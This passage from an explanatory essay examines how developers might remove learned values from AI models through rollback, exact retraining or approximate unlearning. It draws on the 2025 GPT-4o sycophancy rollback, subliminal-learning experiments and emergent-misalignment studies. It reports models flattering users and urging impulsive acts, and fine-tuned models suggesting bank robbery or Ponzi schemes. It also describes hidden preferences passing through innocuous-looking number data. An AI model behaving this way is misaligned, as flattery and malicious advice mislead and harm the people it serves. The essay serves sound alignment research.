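| Approximate unlearning | Adjust the finished weights to imitate the retrained model | About 0.86, if it works |

Deleting the record does not change the model. Of the four, this is the closest to what happened to the woman with the extra ten pounds. Rolling the model back to lesson 5 removes lesson 12, but also the 14 other lessons that came after lesson 5.

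Retraining the model without the episode barely changes its honesty, because the other lessons taught the same thing. Similarly, the woman would probably have grown up honest without the afternoon in the shop, since her parents taught her honesty many other times. If a value came from a single episode, retraining without that episode would remove it entirely, just as Claparède's patient would have had no reason to avoid his hand without the pin.

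Approximate unlearning is hard even in this simple case. Subtracting what a lesson added at the time removes too much, because a model that had skipped that lesson would have learned more from the others. The first lesson added 0.10, so subtracting it would leave 0.78, but a model that had skipped it would have finished at 0.86.

Real models have no single number for honesty, and some lessons matter far more than others. When lessons conflict, their order matters too.

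Rollback returns both dispositions and memories to an earlier state, which no known amnesia does. Piccioni, the Italian doctor, woke up believing it was 2001, but his brain had still been through the next twelve years. Rolling him back would have restored the temper and medical skills he had in 2001, and he would have become kinder only if he had been kinder then. A rolled-back model may still have access to notes written after the checkpoint, unless the developers roll those back too. It could then read about what its later version had done, much as Piccioni read his old emails.

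### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, a model many people used through ChatGPT, because an update had made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company released the update on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

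The cause lay in training, which used several reward signals to score the model's answers and made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback.

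Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that go into the model's context, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The new instructions didn't change the model's weights, so the flattery would presumably have returned if they were removed. Restoring the previous version removed the effects of the new training, because that version had never gone through it.

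The rollback removed the flattery, but it also removed changes from the same update that were meant to help the model use memory and more recent data. OpenAI could in principle have retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal and kept the other changes. But it thought that each change might have contributed to the problem, so it would first have had to find out which ones to leave out.

The rollback did not produce a model free of sycophancy either. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and a rollback restores a model's old faults along with its virtues. It is hard to say how far the model's character moved in either direction because, as with Molaison, nobody had taken the right measurement beforehand. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly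 off, but the company gave more weight to favourable tests and to users who liked the update.

Some of the flattery may also have come from the memories ChatGPT kept about users, which are stored outside the weights. OpenAI had seen cases where these memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. Restoring old weights does not by itself change the memories, so a few users may have kept receiving more flattery than others.

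### Retraining exactly

The surest way to find out what a model would have been like without an episode is to retrain it from scratch with that episode left out. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, explain that complete retraining is generally infeasible for large language models because of the amount of training data. Developers can avoid some of this work by starting from a checkpoint that predates the unwanted material. To remove lesson 12, they would load the checkpoint from after lesson 11 and repeat lessons 13 to 20.

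Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, showed that replaying a model's training without certain examples can remove their influence exactly. During the original training, the system recorded the order of the examples, the random numbers and the size of each adjustment to the weights. The replay used these records but replaced each unwanted example with a blank that had no influence. In a test on a model with about 2.8 billion weights, Abdullah X removed 1,013 of 20,256 training examples. Every weight then matched its counterpart from a separate run in which those examples had no influence. The two runs shared much of their code, so the match does not rule out an error common to both.

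The replay took 3,136 seconds and the original training 3,183, so removing a twentieth of the examples saved almost no time. The unwanted examples were scattered at random, and one came almost at the start, so nearly the whole run had to be repeated. If m unwanted examples are scattered at random through a long run, developers should expect to repeat about m/(m + 1) of it, which is half the run for one example and 95 per cent for twenty. Removing a value that a model learned from thousands of scattered conversations would therefore require repeating nearly all of the training.

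The method also has to be in place before training begins. Developers cannot use it later unless they recorded these details and kept a clean checkpoint.

Even with perfect records, "the model trained without lesson 12" could describe more than one model. Abdullah X also removed examples from a smaller model's training data and closed up the gaps instead of leaving blanks. The remaining examples were the same, but the final weights differed from those produced by leaving blanks. Different weights don't necessarily lead to different conduct, and the experiment did not test whether they did.

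Exact removal may also make little difference to behaviour. In another test, Abdullah X removed 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, and the model's scores on the removed questions stayed almost the same. The other examples may have taught it much the same things, as with the 20 lessons, or it may have barely learned the 400 answers. Nobody had tested the model before this training, and Abdullah X draws no conclusion about the cause.

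Removing an episode is also harder when a model learns from its own behaviour, as GPT-4o did when it was trained with reward signals that rated its answers. Without lesson 12, the model might have written different answers in lesson 13 and received different ratings. Developers can replay the old answers, but a model that had missed lesson 12 would never have written some of them. This is an inference from how such training works, and the replay experiments did not test it. The same difficulty applies to people. If the girl's father had not made her return the chocolate, she might have stolen again at eight and learned a harsher lesson from a shopkeeper.

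### Facts that leave a trace

Because retraining is so expensive, most work on unlearning adjusts a finished model. Qiu and colleagues describe the goal as removing the unwanted content while keeping everything else. One common method runs training in reverse, so that the model is less likely to produce the unwanted text. Another teaches the model substitute answers. Simple versions often damage the model's general ability, because the unwanted text also contains ordinary words that the model uses elsewhere.

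These methods mostly target content, such as a private address or a passage from a book. Researchers who want to remove something more abstract, such as a bias, usually collect examples of it and treat those as the unwanted text. A developer could try this with flattery, but training a model not to produce a thousand flattering answers may teach it a new disposition on top of the old one rather than return it to its state before it learned to flatter.

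A model can also stop giving an answer without losing everything it learned. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small model twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. By the end, the model correctly answered only 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen facts if the training had simply repeated each fact, but 46 per cent if it had presented each fact in many different ways.

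The researchers then looked at 54 cases in which the model had failed every question about a repeated fact. Learning the fact had raised the log-probability the model gave to a sentence stating it, and a median of 69 per cent of that increase remained. Most of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. So newer lessons seem to have displaced the older ones without fully erasing them.

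O'Neill and colleagues call this evidence indirect because it depends on one sentence per fact and they did not show that anyone could recover the lost answers. Other work suggests that recovery is sometimes possible. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that further training raised recall of private details from 42 to 63 per cent in a model that had once learned them, but did not raise it in a model that had never learned them.

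Neither experiment tested values. If values behave like these facts, a model that has stopped flattering people may start again after a little of the wrong training. Its tendency to flatter would then be like W.J.'s memories, which were inaccessible for a few weeks but not destroyed.

### Traits in data that never mention them

To remove the episodes that formed a value, developers first have to find them. A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that a search by subject could miss them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Cloud and colleagues told one model that it loved cats and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes chose cats, although this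 training had not mentioned any animal.

A developer who wanted to remove this preference might search the training data for examples about cats to delete, and find none. The numbers would look harmless. Deleting them and retraining would remove the preference, but the developer would have to suspect the numbers first.

The effect seems to be fragile. Nief and colleagues studied it in models trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. The effect was strongest when the additional set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the model's opening instructions. In one version, a model chose wolves 50 per cent of the time when the test began with the same instructions as the training, but only 13 per cent when it began with none. Before the training, the figure was about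 9 per cent.

These results make it less likely that hidden preferences routinely pass between models in this way. But Cloud and colleagues also reliably found the effect in several OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its training service adjusts the weights. The effect may therefore be a product of LoRA in the open models, but this is unproven for the others. A liking for wolves is also very different from a moral value, and a preference that appears only after certain opening words is hardly a settled disposition.

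If developers train a model with LoRA and keep the additional weights separate, they can later remove those weights and get the original model back exactly. This lets them roll the model back without a saved checkpoint.

### Narrow lessons that change a model broadly

Training a model on one subject can also change how it behaves on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o turned malicious on unrelated subjects after training on insecure code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante and colleagues later gave GPT-4.1 the same kind of training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the change did not occur when the code was secure, or when the training presented insecure code as educational, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something more like "I am the sort of assistant that harms people without telling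 them."

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result with bad advice on health, law, money and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o was asked how to make money quickly and suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice changed the model slightly more than obviously wrong advice did.

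Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after the training. They found that a pattern they called a toxic persona had become more active. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the original model give malicious answers too, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. So the bad advice may have strengthened a character that the model could already imitate, instead of creating one.

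If so, the model's malice had at least two sources, and deleting the bad advice would remove only one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looked for the other in a million web documents of the kind that models learn from before developers turn them into assistants. The documents most closely related to the harmful patterns were about villains, domination and other harmful acts. Training a model on these documents did not reliably make it malicious, but training it on questions and answers based on them did. Evidently a model, like a person, can read about villains without becoming one, and practice in answering as a villain would affects it more.

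Another explanation is that narrow training partly erases the earlier safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) discuss this possibility in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, and they also trained models on real answers from an online chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. This fits the erasure explanation, since good chemistry answers contain no malice to learn. But erasure cannot be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues used bad advice to train a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it changed about as much as the ordinary version.

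What developers need to do depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If the model has acquired a bad disposition, they have to weaken it. If it has lost a good disposition, they have to teach that disposition again, because removing bad material from the finished model would not bring it back. Retraining without the bad lessons would work in either case, because the model would neither acquire the bad disposition nor lose the good one.

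### How readily the change reverses

The change looked easy to undo at first. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and stopped its malicious answers by training it on 200 harmless examples. Harmless examples worked even when they were unrelated to good conduct. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested many combinations of harmful and corrective training in three families of models. Most of the corrections left little misalignment, whether or not they were closely related to the original harm.

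Correction worked less well in a study by Vaugrante and colleagues, which scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. The original GPT-4.1 models averaged 0.07. Training on wrong trivia answers raised the average to 0.71, and subsequent training on the correct answers lowered it only to 0.43. The largest model recovered much better than the average, from 0.80 to 0.18, so much of the remaining harm was in the two smaller ones. The score counted only the worst of ten answers to each question, so a model that gave nine decent answers could still score badly.

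Whether corrective training works also depends on what the harmful training damaged. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that one type of corrective training reduced the misalignment from two harmful sets of examples but had no effect on the misalignment from bad medical advice. The researchers suggest that it works by restoring an ability that the first two sets had weakened. This would explain the difference, because the medical advice had not weakened that ability.

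More direct attempts to remove the disposition have also failed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that three different edits to a model's weights did not remove it. It also describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from the bad persona during training, and broad misalignment rose from about 24 to 51 per cent. The experiment used a single training run per condition and the result may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that suppressing a pattern while a model learns can backfire.

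A model that behaves well again may not have returned to its original state. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after a misaligned model had recovered, a few steps of renewed harmful training brought the misalignment back in full. The longer the original harmful training had lasted, the faster the model adapted when it was trained on the same material again. Corrective training produces the equivalent of a former smoker, who may refuse a cigarette today but would be at greater risk from smoking one than someone who has never smoked. Rollback would produce the equivalent of the person who has never smoked.

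Some researchers doubt that any of this shows a deep change. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that both the misalignment and its reversal depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples appeared to correct a model almost at once. When the researchers evened out a superficial difference between the data sets without altering their meaning, they could misalign and correct the same model repeatedly. They suggest that some of the reported changes may reflect such superficial features, or the way researchers test the models, rather than a stable change inside the models.

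This criticism weakens the claim that narrow training gives a model a new character. It also weakens the claim that a small correction restores the old one, because the correction may have relied on the same superficial features. Developers who need to be sure that no effect of the bad training remains should therefore prefer rollback or retraining to correction, if either is practical.

### A learner raised like a child

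Current language models store what they know and how they tend to behave in the same weights, so developers cannot easily roll back one without the other. A different kind of AI might keep them further apart. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has described how engineers might one day build AI on the same general plan as the human brain. In his account, one part of the brain contains innate drives set by evolution, such as hunger and some social instincts. A much larger part starts out knowing almost nothing and learns during life. It builds a picture of the world and learns which thoughts and plans the innate drives will favour, so that some come to seem good and others bad.

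An AI of this kind would acquire its values somewhat as a child does. Suppose its designers give it a drive that makes other people's distress unpleasant to it. Early on, it breaks a cup and lies about it, and its caregiver is upset. After several such incidents, the thought of lying becomes unpleasant. The drive is built in, the dislike of lying is a learned value, and the incident with the cup is an episode.

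The following is inference from that design, since nobody has run these operations on such a learner.

| Operation | Innate drives | Learned values | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the memory of the cup | Unchanged | Unchanged | The cup is gone |
| Rolling back everything to before the cup | As they were then | As they were then | The cup and all later episodes are gone |
| Raising the learner again without the cup | Unchanged | Probably similar, if other episodes taught the same thing | A different life from that point on |
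| Approximate unlearning of the dislike of lying | Unchanged, if the change is precise | Weaker, perhaps with a trace left | Probably unchanged |

Deleting the memory of the cup is the closest to amnesia. Like Boswell, the learner would keep its dislike but could no longer say where it came from.

If engineers stored the learned values separately, they could also restore an early copy of those values and leave every memory in place. No human injury does this cleanly. The learner would remember the broken cup, the upset face and that it used to mind lying, but it would no longer mind. This resembles Harlow's account of Phineas Gage, except that the learner would have returned to an earlier state, whereas Gage was injured.

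But the change might not last. When the learner recalled the cup, it would also recall how upset the person had been, and its innate drive could respond to the memory much as it had responded to the event. After enough recollection, it might come to dislike lying again. Although a value already in place doesn't depend on the record of the episode that formed it, that record could help rebuild the value after engineers had removed it. To remove the value permanently, they would also have to delete the episodes.

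The old values might also fit badly with the learner's newer understanding of the world. An early copy of the values would date from a time when the learner had only simple ideas of people, money or promises. It might assign no value to ideas the learner acquired later, or the wrong value to ideas that had since changed. Rolling back everything together avoids this problem but also erases everything the learner has found out since.

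None of these operations corrects a fault in the learner's drives. Suppose the designers made the learner enjoy praise but feel no discomfort at other people's distress. It might grow up to flatter people, as GPT-4o did when its training gave too much weight to approval. Rolling it back would remove the flattery, but if it then lived among people who enjoyed flattery, it would learn to flatter them again. The designers would have to change its drives and then raise it from the beginning.
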